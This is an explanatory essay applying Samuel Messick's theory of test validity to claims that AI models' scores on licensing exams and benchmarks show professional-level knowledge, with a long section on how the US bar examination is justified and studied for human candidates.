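# Do high exam scores show that an AI has professional-level knowledge? Messick's theory of validity applied to licensing exams and benchmarks

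## Messick's account of validity

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often report their models' scores on professional licensing exams, or on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in the same multiple-choice style, usually as evidence of expertise. If a model scores 90% on a licensing-style law test, for example, the developer or a newspaper may conclude that it has professional-level knowledge of law. Whether the score supports that conclusion is a question about validity. In psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation or use of a score. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in Princeton, gave the best-known modern account of validity in the late 1980s, and most later writers have either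 built on it or argued against it.

The 90% in the example is the share of items (single questions) that the model answered correctly, either pooled over all items or averaged over subjects. Anyone with the answer key can check it. But people can't observe professional-level knowledge directly, in a model or in a newly qualified lawyer, so they have to infer it from what the model or lawyer does. Psychometricians call an attribute of this kind a construct.

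### Four claims from one score

Someone who cites the 90% may have any of four claims in mind, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model answers these items correctly, nine times in ten.
2. It knows the subject that the items test.
3. It has professional-level knowledge, meaning knowledge sufficient, when used with skill and judgment, for problems met in entry-level practice.
4. It is fit to do the work.

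A test-taker who had memorised the answer key could answer the items correctly while knowing nothing about the subject. A good student of contract law may know the doctrine on the syllabus but not know what to do when a client brings a box of letters and no clear question. And a lawyer who knows everything the job requires may still miss deadlines or mislead the court, which is why fitness to practise covers more than knowledge.

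In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the psychometric idea of validity to AI evaluation. In their process, researchers first decide what a claim is about and state it, then find or design the evidence and judge whether it is enough. Their opening example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Concluding that a system that succeeds on Olympiad problems can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook requires a small inference, while concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires a much larger one. The further a claim goes beyond what researchers measured, the more evidence they need to support it.

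Stating the claim first matters because someone who has already seen the score can pick the interpretation that suits them and retreat to a more modest one under pressure. When a critic asks for proof that the model knows law, the developer can reply that the model got the questions right. Salaudeen and colleagues do permit the reverse order, starting from an existing benchmark and working out what it can support, since much AI research proceeds that way, but the resulting claim is narrower.

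Salaudeen and colleagues' main worked example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. If the claim is only that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those sciences, GPQA measures that ability directly. It is still necessary to check whether the questions cover those sciences adequately and whether the result carries over to other settings. A claim about graduate-level scientific questions in general needs evidence that GPQA accuracy predicts performance on other such questions. In the original GPQA paper, Salaudeen and colleagues found no test of GPQA scores against later performance on specialised assessments. They found even wider gaps in the evidence for a claim about general reasoning, and could not tell whether the benchmark measured scientific reasoning or domain knowledge and memory.

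They use "criterion" for anything directly measurable, including a test score. Here the word has its older, narrower meaning of an outcome outside the test, such as patient deaths or the quality of legal work, with which researchers compare the scores.

### How three kinds of validity became one

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists judged tests mainly by criteria in that narrower sense. By the 1920s, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, testers called a test valid for any criterion it estimated accurately. If scores on a selection test tracked later job performance, the test was valid for selection. Besides this criterion validity, there was content validity, the judgment of experts that the questions covered the subject. Neither helped much with an attribute like anxiety, which has no syllabus and no agreed outcome to compare scores with.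 In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed construct validity for such cases. The researcher writes down a theory of how the attribute should relate to other attributes and to observable things, which they called a nomological network, and then checks whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl's conclusion: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

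Test makers could therefore treat the three validities as substitutes and supply whichever was easiest to get. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), called this view fragmented and incomplete. Messick had already worked out an alternative in the book-length report *Validity* (1987) and in a 1989 chapter, also titled *Validity*, for the handbook *Educational Measurement*. It made construct validity the whole of validity and treated the other two as sources of evidence for it. Roughly, the reasoning is that expert approval of the questions helps show what the test covers, but not what test-takers do when they answer. A correlation with job performance is informative only with some account of why scores and performance should be related, and that account is a theory about what the score means. Both kinds of evidence therefore contribute to a single judgment about the score's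 meaning. Lorrie Shepard, in *Evaluating Test Validity* (1993), described the 1989 chapter as a landmark and as the culmination of a decade of change in the theory.

Not everyone accepts the merger. Denny Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores. Salaudeen and colleagues, following Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, keep the kinds of validity apart. They argue that a test that reliably predicts something useful can be worth having even when nobody can say what it measures. That is a fair point about prediction, but it matters less for claims of professional knowledge, because knowledge is a construct on either view, and Salaudeen and colleagues also require construct validity for claims about constructs.

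### The definition and the two threats

Messick defines validity as an overall judgment of how far empirical evidence and theoretical rationales support the adequacy and appropriateness of the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Validity therefore belongs to the interpretation, and the claim "the bar exam is valid" is incomplete unless it specifies what the score is supposed to mean and for whom. Validity comes in degrees and can change. Whether a score keeps its meaning when the test is used with new groups or in new settings is an open empirical question, and Messick concludes that validation is a continuing process. The definition does not exclude language models, a new kind of test-taker, because Messick uses "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour and allows that scores may describe groups, objects or institutions as well as persons. However, the validity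 evidence for licensing exams comes from human candidates and does not automatically transfer to language models.

A test score can misrepresent a construct in two ways. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment, so the size of a threat matters more than its presence.

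Irrelevant variance can make scores too low or too high. Poor readers score lower on a history test written in dense prose than their knowledge of history warrants. Messick called this construct-irrelevant difficulty. Its opposite, construct-irrelevant easiness, arises when a stray clue in the wording or format gives the answer away, or when some test-takers happen to be highly familiar with the material. Messick's example is a reading comprehension test whose passage some readers already know well. They may answer every question correctly, but their answers are poor evidence of how well they read. Likewise, a sight-reading exam in music doesn't test sight-reading if the candidate has practised the piece for years. Familiarity has this effect whether it is deliberate or accidental.

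The parallel with language models is close. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, which may contain the test items or near copies of them. This overlap is called contamination. Suppose a model has seen a share *f* of the items before and gets all of those right, and gets a share *p* of the unfamiliar items right. Its score is then *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. If the score is 90% and half of the items were familiar, accuracy on the unfamiliar items was 80%. If three quarters were familiar, it was 60%. Blind guessing, which Messick also lists as a source of irrelevant variance, has a milder effect at this score. On a test with four options per item, a test-taker who knows 87% of the answers and guesses the rest will average about 90%.

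Human candidates also study past papers, and this is not usually thought to invalidate their scores. A candidate who learns from an old question how the rule against hearsay works has gained legal knowledge and can use it on a question with different facts, while one who only recognises the question has learned which letter to mark. Prior exposure can produce either result, or a mixture, so evidence of contamination alone does not show how far a score is inflated.

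Messick conceded that what counts as irrelevant is often contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics to others might be a nuisance factor in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader attribute that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, exact recall of statutory wording may be part of professional knowledge of law or just a convenience that any practitioner gets from a database, depending on how one defines the construct. Critics and defenders of a model's score can therefore disagree about whether such recall should count even if they agree on all the facts about the model.

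Messick worried mostly about people whose scores were unfairly low. With AI models, the worry is usually that scores are undeservedly high. Irrelevant difficulty can affect models too, for example when an automatic grader fails to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format.

### Six aspects of validity

Messick treated validity as a single concept but distinguished six aspects of it so that nobody would overlook part of the argument. Average accuracy is much more relevant to some of these aspects than to others.

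The content aspect concerns whether the items are relevant to the construct and, as a set, representative of it. To judge this, test makers first have to define the boundaries of the domain. Messick mentions analyses of jobs, tasks and curricula as ways to do so; for licensing exams, test makers usually use a practice analysis, a study of what new members of the profession do. Experts then compare the items with the domain. Relevance is easier to achieve than representativeness. For example, a test with two hundred good questions on contract law and none on criminal law contains only relevant items but represents legal practice badly. Messick wanted test makers to sample tasks by their functional importance, and observed that this could mean what people do in the job or what distinguishes experts in it, which would usually lead to different tasks. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the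 items are relevant or representative, since a model could score 90% on questions based on a careful practice analysis or on whatever old exam papers were free to download.

The substantive aspect concerns response processes, meaning what the test-taker does to reach an answer. If a question appears to require applying a rule to a set of facts, Messick insisted on evidence that the people answering it do that. Such evidence can come from asking them to think aloud, recording their eye movements, timing each part of a task, or building mathematical and computer models of the process. Messick thought direct probes of this kind were possibly the most illuminating evidence of all. With a language model, researchers can alter a question and see whether the answer changes when, and only when, it should. The average score does not show how the model reached its answers, because a right answer earns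 the same mark whatever process produced it.

The structural aspect of validity concerns scoring, including whether it makes sense to average the items. Pooling all the items into one percentage is compensatory scoring, in which strength in one area offsets weakness in another. Take a test of 200 four-option items, 20 in each of ten subjects. A model that gets 18 right in every subject scores 90%. So does a model that gets 175 of the 180 items right in nine subjects and 5 of 20 in the tenth, which is what guessing would produce. If the tenth subject is drug dosage, few people would describe the two models the same way. Messick objected that Michael Kane's analysis of a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus had not examined whether it was sensible for good performance on some algebra skills to make up for poor performance on others, as the total score allowed. The alternatives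 are separate pass marks or minimum requirements across the whole profile of skills. The right choice depends on the construct. If test-takers who are strong in nine subjects are nearly always strong in the tenth, a total score omits little important information. Showing this requires scores by subject from many test-takers, and a pattern found in people would need to be tested separately in models.

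The average score provides some evidence of generalizability, which is how far a result extends beyond the particular items to other tasks, occasions, settings, groups of test-takers and graders. A licensing-style test has the advantage of many short items. Messick noted that long, realistic tasks take so much time that an assessment can include only a few, which gives more depth but less breadth. If the 200 items are a random draw from a large pool, the standard error of a 90% score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 200, or about two percentage points, so accuracy on the whole pool is probably between 86% and 94%. But this calculation doesn't cover open questions, a client's own account of the facts, or the same items under a different prompt, all of which have to be tested separately.

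The external aspect concerns how scores relate to things outside the test. Convergent evidence shows that the scores agree with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that they do not agree too closely with measures of something else. If models' law exam scores closely tracked their trivia quiz scores, and tracked their skill at drafting contracts no more closely, one would suspect that the exam was measuring general recall. Comparisons with a criterion also belong here. So, arguably, do comparisons that Messick found more telling than ordinary correlations, such as whether scores rise after instruction in the subject. A single score for one model cannot provide any of this evidence, since a correlation needs several test-takers or several versions of the same one. Salaudeen and colleagues grant that when a change in training methods improves results across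 several benchmarks, it tends to improve results on new tasks too. That supports using benchmarks to tell which of two methods is better, but it is weaker support for claims about a model's level of knowledge, including the claim that it is professional-level.

The consequential aspect is the last and most disputed. It covers the value implications of interpreting a score and the actual and potential effects of using it, good and bad. Messick did not think that a harmful effect makes a test use invalid by itself; the cause of the harm matters. Suppose a clinic relies on a model because of its exam score, and the model mishandles referral letters, which the exam never included. The harm then comes from construct underrepresentation and counts against the validity of the interpretation. If the model does well and the clinic dismisses staff, the harm may be serious, but in Messick's scheme it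 is a problem of social policy. Evidence on consequences comes from following what people do with the score, so an average calculated before anyone has used the model cannot provide it. Some theorists would drop this aspect altogether. *Defining and distinguishing validity*, for example, treats the meaning of a score and the justification for using it as incompatible concerns.

### The five sources of evidence in the 2014 *Standards*

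The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes the testing profession's rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, jointly with two larger bodies, the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The textbook *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* describes it as among the most authoritative sources on measurement in the social sciences. The *Standards* adopted the unified view in stages, in its 1985 and 1999 editions. The 2014 edition lists five sources of validity evidence, which match Messick's aspects fairly closely.

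| Messick's aspect | Nearest counterpart in the 2014 *Standards* |
| --- | --- |
| Content | Test content |
| Substantive | Response processes |
| Structural | Internal structure |
| Generalizability | No source of its own; partly relations to other variables, partly the separate treatment of reliability (the consistency of scores across repetitions) |
| External | Relations to other variables |
| Consequential | Consequences of testing |

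The correspondence is loose in places. Internal structure in the *Standards* is mainly about whether the relations among items fit the construct, while Messick's structural aspect puts more weight on whether the scoring rule fits it. The most important difference for AI benchmarks is that the *Standards* has no separate source for generalizability. Someone who uses the five sources as a checklist could finish without considering whether the result holds when the prompt or question format changes.

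The *Standards* are being revised. AERA announced the committee in charge in June 2024 (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). According to NCME's *President's Message* of June 2026, the revision was on track for public comment in early fall. In October, the front page of APA's comment portal (2026) had no call for comments on the *Standards*. No new edition had appeared by the autumn of 2026, and the newest version on the *Standards* website's *Open Access files* page is that of 2014. A new edition of *Educational Measurement*, the handbook that carried Messick's chapter, came out in December 2025, according to NCME's *Fifth Edition of Educational Measurement Published*.

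### Interpretation, use and the four cells

Messick also arranged the whole theory in a two-by-two table. The columns separate interpreting a score from using it. The rows separate evidence from consequences as possible grounds for justifying either one.

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Evidence** | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility |
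| **Consequences** | Construct validity, plus value implications | Construct validity, relevance, utility and value implications, plus social consequences |

Suppose a hospital is considering using a model to sort incoming patients by urgency, and the case for it is a 90% score on a medical licensing test. The top left cell holds the evidence that the score reflects medical knowledge. The cell to its right adds evidence that this knowledge is relevant to sorting patients and that the benefits of relying on the score outweigh the drawbacks. A model could have the medical knowledge and still be unsuited to sorting patients if urgency depended mostly on things that a nurse sees and the model does not.

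The bottom left cell concerns the label given to a score. Messick lists competence among the constructs whose value implications are many and debatable, and notes that such implications often prompt action. The label "professional-level" implies that the AI can be trusted, and perhaps that its work is worth a fee. "Answers 90% of multiple-choice questions in medicine" describes the same result but implies much less. Anyone who chooses the stronger label is responsible for showing that the evidence supports it. The bottom right cell adds the actual and potential consequences for patients and staff. For that cell, Messick advises comparing the proposed use with alternatives, including other ways to achieve the same purpose. One alternative here might be for the hospital to train more nurses.

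Construct validity appears in all four cells, so the hospital must still ask what the score means even if the outcome in one ward is good. Messick admitted that the boundaries are fuzzy, since interpreting a score is already a way of using it. Even so, the table separates claims that people easily confuse. Claims that a test-taker knows the subject or has professional-level knowledge are interpretations, and belong in the left-hand column. Claims that a test-taker is fit to do the work are nearly always made to support some use of the score, so they need the right-hand column too.

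### When some of the evidence is missing

Messick did not intend these as a list of requirements, which few existing tests would meet. Validity cannot rest on any one form of evidence, Messick wrote, but "neither does validity require any one form", provided that there is defensible convergent and discriminant evidence for what the score means. The standard example is a study comparing scores with a criterion, which researchers sometimes have to do without because the samples are too small, the criterion is unreliable or contaminated, or the scores are too close together for a correlation to show up. The tester must then rely more on other evidence and argue compellingly that it justifies the interpretation despite the gap.

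A critic cannot dismiss an AI model's exam score merely because nobody has followed its patients or clients for five years. For most licensing exams, such evidence is hard to get even for people, and the problem of bunched scores also applies to the leading models, which now score very close together on some tests. But a developer who has no evidence on response processes, or none from outside the test, has to explain why the conclusion holds anyway. A very high score is not a sufficient explanation, because a model would also score very high if the items were familiar to it.

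It is less clear which missing evidence to collect first. Kane sets out the argument as a chain of inferences and looks for evidence where the chain is weakest. Messick thought this helpful but warned that the argument might itself be incomplete or off target, which would misdirect the search. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* instead cites four considerations from Cronbach: how uncertain the matter is beforehand, how much information a study would yield, what it would cost, and how much the result would help those who disagree reach agreement. By those standards, rewording a few hundred exam questions and giving them to a model again is an obvious early step, because it costs little and both sides can say in advance what result would change their minds.

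## The bar examination: how a licensing test is justified for people

A model's score on a licensing exam is persuasive largely because of what the same exam means for people. Nearly every American state requires law graduates to pass a bar examination before they may practise, and examiners have long had to explain why a day or two of written questions should help decide who becomes a lawyer. *The Role of Licensure Tests* (2005), by Kane, gives one of the clearest explanations. Kane, whose work treats validation as a chain of inferences, was research director of the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) for eight years. The NCBE writes exam material for 54 of the 56 US jurisdictions, by its own count in March 2026.

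A licensing exam is meant to protect the public from unnecessary risk by keeping out people who lack the basic knowledge, skills and judgment that clients need. It does not guarantee good service or rank those who pass. Kane defines competence as the ability to use professional knowledge, skill and judgment to solve the kinds of problems that come up in practice, and considers three ways a test could provide evidence of it.

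### Three ways to justify a licensing test

Testing candidates by watching them work works best for narrow licences, such as permission to operate one kind of equipment. It is harder in law, where examiners would have to judge the performances they saw and generalise from those to the problems that new lawyers usually meet. A real case can take months, nobody can write the scoring rules in advance, and examiners will not let an unlicensed candidate take serious risks with a client, so the work they can watch isn't typical. People also perform very unevenly, even across similar tasks. Kane cites the National Board of Medical Examiners, which spent three years trying to develop a reliable bedside examination of medical students. When two observers rated the same student in two different situations, they agreed no more often than chance. Watching many more tasks would average out some of this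 variation, but it would be expensive. An apprenticeship provides more observations, but mostly in one office, under a supervisor who knows the apprentice personally and may be stricter or kinder than others.

Employers and universities usually justify their tests by showing that scores predict later job ratings or grades. If they do, it doesn't matter much what the questions look like. A licensing body that tried this would need a measure of how well lawyers serve their clients, and it would have to work for both criminal defence and tax. Income and awards are easy to collect but are poor evidence of client protection. The most fundamental obstacle, according to Kane (2012) in *What the Bar Examination Must Achieve*, is that candidates who fail do not practise. This rules out the most important comparison, which is between the work of people who pass and the work of people who fail.

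The standard approach is therefore to test particular competencies. Examiners choose knowledge and skills that lawyers would struggle to practise effectively without, and that a written test can measure fairly and consistently. They leave out scheduling because it is routine, and mostly leave out negotiation because it is hard to score. The exam then tests mainly the ability to apply legal principles to a set of facts.

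Suppose a candidate answers 150 of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly. To conclude that this was a good performance, the examiners need a correct answer key and, if there are essays, graders who agree with one another. To conclude that the candidate can apply the law across all the subjects tested, and not just in those 200 cases, they also need a large, representative sample of questions, without irrelevant features that make the questions easier or harder. The examiners never see the candidate work with a client, so to conclude that the candidate is ready for practice, they also need reason to think that lawyers depend on these competencies, and a sensible pass mark.

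Most of the evidence for this chain concerns content. The 1999 edition of the *Standards*, which Kane quotes, recommends relying mainly on expert judgment that the test represents the occupation, because no outcome data exist for people without a licence. Messick warned that such judgment does not examine how candidates reach their answers (their response processes), but this gap is tolerable with human candidates. A graduate who picks the right course of action in 150 unfamiliar disputes has almost certainly read the facts and applied some law to them, because people have few other ways of doing it. Kane does not defend this assumption at length and hardly needs to for people, but whether it holds for a language model is an open question.

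### From practice analysis to pass mark

Test makers start from a practice analysis. NCBE had completed one in 2012, but the profession had changed since then, according to NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner. NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force* describes the next one, a national survey about the work of newly licensed lawyers, defined as those licensed for three years or less. *Bar Examiners Task Force Releases Phase 2 Report on National Practice Analysis*, from the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS), reports nearly 15,000 valid responses, 21% of them from new lawyers. According to NCBE, 44% of respondents worked in private firms, 17% in government, 14% in solo practice and 14% in-house.

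The sample is large and varied, though most respondents were describing someone else's job. Of the 11,693 who answered a question about their experience with new lawyers, 27% had last worked with or supervised one at least five years earlier. Such a survey is good evidence of which tasks and subjects come up, but weaker evidence of what happens to clients when a new lawyer doesn't know something, which also matters for choosing what to test. Kane uses a phrase from medicine, "uncommon but harmful if missed", to describe the problems that deserve extra weight.

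IAALS's *Building a Better Bar* drew on 50 focus groups and argued that the profession had never had a clear understanding of minimum competence. It proposed a different definition made up of twelve "building blocks", including interpreting legal materials, understanding threshold concepts in many subjects, and acting professionally. Some of these are close to what the bar exam already tests. If the others also belong to the construct, a written exam underrepresents it, however good its questions are.

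Test makers turn the results of the practice analysis into specifications, which set the mix of questions on each exam. Because testing time is limited, licensing tests usually ask a few questions on each of many subjects. The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), the version most candidates have taken in recent years, has three parts. The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) consists of 200 multiple-choice questions and counts for 50% of the score. Six essays count for 30%, and two 90-minute performance tasks, in which candidates do simulated legal work, count for 20%.

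In *Reflections on Bar Examining*, Kane (2009) says that questions should describe a realistic situation and ask what to do about it or what follows from it, since simple recall is less relevant to practice. They should have no tricks, such as a filing deadline missed by one day because of a leap year. For multiple-choice questions, the writers and reviewers try to ensure that one option is clearly the best. After an exam, statisticians can also look for questions that are harder for one group of candidates than for others of the same ability. California's State Bar did this for 20 exams from 2009 to 2019 and found no major areas of concern, although it recommended further work.

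The questions change from one sitting to the next, so raw marks are not comparable. Examiners adjust for differences in difficulty with a statistical procedure called equating, so that a given scaled score represents roughly the same level of performance each time. They also check reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a repeat of the test would rank the candidates identically. Kane puts the MBE at about 0.9 and the written part at about 0.7. The essays and performance tasks in the written part are still worth including because they cover skills that multiple-choice questions miss.

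Kane recommends compensatory scoring of the MBE and the written part together, mainly for statistical reasons. If a qualified candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of three papers, and the chances are independent, the probability of passing all three is 0.95³, or about 86%. Requiring a pass on each paper therefore means that small measurement errors fail more qualified candidates. This argument concerns fairness to a person who sits the exam on one day and may have been unlucky. It does not settle Messick's question of whether averaging suits the construct, and it has less force for a model that researchers can test a hundred times.

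Setting a pass mark requires a judgment about how much is enough. Studies can inform it, but Kane calls the choice primarily a policy issue, and the differences among American states support this view. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) lists UBE pass marks for July 2026 of 260 out of 400 in Minnesota, 266 in New York and 270 in Texas. A candidate who scored 263 would therefore have passed in Minnesota but failed in New York. Iowa's mark was 266 in February and 260 in July.

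For about thirty years California used a pass mark of 1440 on a 2000-point scale, the second highest in the country. In 2017 a panel of twenty experts sorted essays and performance answers from an earlier exam by whether they showed minimum competence, and the consultant who analysed the results arrived at a median of 1439. Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the California Cut Score*, report that the study was widely criticised because it ignored the multiple-choice section, the panel's instructions were confusing, and there was no practice analysis specific to California at the time. The state's Supreme Court kept the mark at 1440 in 2017 and lowered it to 1390 in 2020.

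The choice of pass mark has consequences of the kind Messick wanted test users to examine. Winick and colleagues analyzed records of 85,727 people who took the California exam. With a pass mark of 1440, about 80.5% of white candidates eventually passed, compared with 53.1% of Black candidates. In simulations with a pass mark of 1300, the gap fell from 27.4 percentage points to 14.5.

### The NextGen exam

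NCBE has begun to replace the UBE with the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, which puts more emphasis on practical skills. More than 10,000 people took part in trials. In its launch announcement in May 2026, NCBE declared the exam ready, citing a report that included results from a January trial. In July, 2,640 candidates in ten jurisdictions completed the first real sitting, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). FindLaw (2026) reported software failures during that sitting. According to The Bar Examiner (2026), candidates receive a single score between 500 and 750, with no separate marks for sections or question types. Scoring therefore remains compensatory.

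By 12 November, the results in NCBE's table included these:

| Jurisdiction | Pass mark, July 2026 | Passed, July 2026 (NextGen) | Passed, July 2025 (older UBE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connecticut | 616 | 63% | 58% |
| Idaho | 616 | 80% | 81% |
| Maryland | 616 | 69% | 63% |
| Missouri | 610 | 77% | 79% |
| Oregon | 615 | 80% | 75% |
| Washington | 610 | 74% | 72% |

The similar pass rates are reassuring for candidates, but they are not evidence that the new exam measures competence better or worse than the old one, because different people took it and each jurisdiction had to choose a pass mark on a new scale. The evidence so far concerns the exam's content and scoring. The first lawyers licensed through the NextGen exam have only just qualified, so nobody can yet know how they will perform.

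### Necessary but not sufficient

Kane concludes that the competencies on the bar exam are "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective practice. A lawyer who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, but knowing it does not make someone a good negotiator. A low score is therefore evidence that a candidate is unprepared, while a high score rules out only one reason for being unprepared. Once someone knows enough law for entry-level work, knowing more may not improve the work, and Kane says that candidates with higher scores will not necessarily do better than those with lower ones. An employer who treated the top tenth of bar candidates as the top tenth of future lawyers would be using the score for a purpose its designers disclaim.

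Licensing bodies get the rest of their evidence from law schools and from character and fitness checks. Law schools observe students over several years and can set projects that last for months. The checks screen for a record of dishonesty or a problem such as substance abuse. Neither source is precise, but together with the exam they cover more of what a lawyer needs than any one of them alone.

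An invented example shows how much depends on this other evidence. Suppose that 1,000 people graduate from law school, 800 of them have the knowledge needed for practice, and 760 of those 800 also have the other skills. A perfect test of knowledge passes exactly the 800. Of those who pass, 760 are ready for practice, or 95%. An observer might conclude that the test is an excellent measure of readiness. Now suppose that only half of those with the knowledge, 400 people, have the other skills. The same perfect test again passes 800 candidates, but only 50% of them are ready. In general, with a perfect knowledge test,

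P(ready | pass) = P(other skills | knowledge),

and the right-hand side is a fact about the people who take the test. No improvement to the questions can change it. The 200 who fail are unready in both cases, which is why failure is the more dependable signal.

Real tests make mistakes, but moderate errors change the results less than one might expect. Suppose the test wrongly fails 5% of the people who have the knowledge and wrongly passes 5% of those who don't, regardless of their other skills. It now passes 770 people, of whom 722 (94%) are ready in the favourable case and 380 (49%) in the unfavourable case. In the favourable case, 38 of the 230 who fail are ready, so failing is no longer conclusive, but it is still strong evidence that a person is not ready.

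There is some reason to think the proportion is nearer the favourable case for law graduates. They have completed a long course, dealt with other people all their lives and, in most places, passed a character check. A language model that passes the exam has no such record, so any claim that it has the other skills needs separate evidence.

### Bar scores and the quality of legal work

Critics of the exam don't accept expert judgment as sufficient, and several groups have looked for a relationship between scores and what lawyers do. An early study, in 1980, had 485 people who had just taken the California bar exam spend two more days acting as counsel in two invented cases, according to the blog Excess of Democracy. They interviewed clients played by actors, drafted briefs and cross-examined witnesses. Klein (1983), in *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills*,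 concluded that the exam and the simulation measured similar but not identical skills. This is convergent evidence in Messick's sense, and it supports the middle of the chain, from answers to usable skill. But a two-day simulation leaves out much of legal practice, including how reliably a lawyer responds to clients.

The most direct study of real practice is *Putting the Bar to the Test*, by Jason Scott, Stephen Goggin and colleagues. They contacted 1,414 lawyers who had taken the Nevada bar exam between 2014 and February 2020 and got usable responses from 524. They asked each lawyer to name two supervisors, two peers and a judge, who rated the lawyer on 26 skills from 1 to 5, with descriptions of behaviour attached to the levels. The researchers then compared these ratings with the lawyers' first-attempt exam scores, adjusting for factors such as age and time since the exam.

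The relationships between exam results and ratings were mostly positive and small. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with ratings that were higher by about 4% of the scale (0.2 points) from judges, 2% from supervisors and 1% from the lawyers themselves, with no difference in ratings from peers. Lawyers who had passed first time got supervisor ratings about 5% higher than those who had not. Considered alone, neither the total score nor passing first time explained more than 12% of the variation in any set of ratings. The study concludes that the exam, as Nevada gave it, does not support valid inferences about how effective a lawyer will be. Nevada's Supreme Court drew on the findings when it overhauled its licensing system, according to UC Law SF (2025), the San Francisco law school whose leaders co-wrote the study.

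The conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. Explaining 12% of the variation corresponds to a modest but not negligible correlation of about 0.35. The lawyers chose their own raters, nearly all the ratings fell between 3 and 5, and everyone in the sample had eventually passed. Each of these could hide part of a real relationship. However, 84 of the participants had failed at their first attempt, and about half of them received ratings at or above the average. Evidently, people can fail by some margin on one occasion and still become good lawyers, at least if they go on to pass.

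The Nevada researchers and Kane also disagree about what the exam has to do. The Nevada researchers argue that if the exam measures competence, then competence should rise with the score. Kane denies that licensing scores have to predict performance at all, and would expect only a weak relationship among people who are already above the threshold. This reply protects the exam from the Nevada result, but a defender who accepts it can no longer claim that a very high score indicates an especially good lawyer. The remaining claim, that people without the tested knowledge would practise badly, is very hard to test with outcome data. A small study by Foster (2021), which the Nevada researchers discuss, gives some reason to doubt it. Foster gave a simulated MBE to 16 lawyers with a reputation for excellence, and none reached a passing score. They had nothing at stake, and specialists forget subjects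 they never use, but the result suggests that good lawyers can do without some of what the exam requires candidates to remember.

### Bar scores and discipline

Other researchers use professional discipline as the criterion. Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected the public records of 240,707 California lawyers. Individual bar scores are confidential, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical admission test results of the lawyer's law school. Their model, fitted to 104,992 lawyers, gives the log-odds of discipline as

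15.98 − 0.138*s* − 0.186*t* + 0.0016*st*,

where *s* is the estimated bar score divided by ten and *t* is years since admission. Over a 35-year career, the predicted chance of discipline is 8.8% for a lawyer who scored 1440, 16.8% for one who scored 1350, and 3.7% for one with the average score of first-time passers.

As a check, Anderson and Muller compared lawyers admitted in December, nearly all of whom had passed first time, with those admitted in June, many of whom had failed before. After they adjusted for the mixture, the 35-year rates were about 3.8% and over 12%. This comparison doesn't depend on the estimated scores, so the relationship is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the model. Anderson and Muller do not claim that low scores cause misconduct, and they call the predictive power of their measures modest.

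The main dispute is over how discipline relates to legal knowledge. Winick and colleagues cite a Connecticut study in which 20% of sanctions were for failing to communicate with clients and 18% for lack of diligence, while only about 4% concerned competence. They also repeat Deborah Merritt's observation that almost no one is disciplined in the first ten years, which would be surprising if the cause were a gap in what lawyers knew when they started. Low scores may also be associated with other factors that lead to discipline, such as solo practice, where complaints are more common. In Messick's terms, discipline is a contaminated criterion, so a correlation between it and exam scores is weak evidence that the exam measures knowledge.

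In their own analysis, Winick and colleagues compared pass marks with rates of complaints, charges and sanctions in up to 48 jurisdictions from 2013 to 2018. They found no statistically significant relationship, and concluded that a high pass mark does not protect the public better than a lower one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because states differ greatly in how readily they discipline lawyers. Discipline also usually comes late, so many of the lawyers sanctioned in those years had qualified long before. This result and Anderson and Muller's could both be right, because Winick and colleagues compared recorded discipline between states, while Anderson and Muller compared lawyers within one state.

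Places that license some graduates without an exam come closest to supplying the missing half of the comparison. Wisconsin still has this arrangement, called diploma privilege. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) studied four states that abolished it in the 1980s. Lawyers who had entered without an exam received public sanctions at about the same rate as the others for ten years. Small differences appeared after that, and larger but still modest ones after twenty years. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* (Markovic, 2022) found that diploma privilege had no effect on misconduct in Wisconsin. Lawyers there have the same rate of public discipline whichever way they entered, according to the passage Lat quotes in *Notice And Comment*.

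These studies limit how much the exam can be reducing discipline, but they are not very sensitive to the danger that concerns Kane, because most graduates admitted by diploma would have passed anyway. Suppose that one in ten would have failed, and that those people had a 10% chance of discipline over a career instead of the usual 5%. The rate for the whole group would then be 5.5%, only half a point above normal, even though the risk among the unprepared had doubled. The graduates had also been through law school, so the studies estimate the effect of adding an exam to a legal education, not the effect of an exam alone.

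## MMLU: one average over 57 academic and professional subjects

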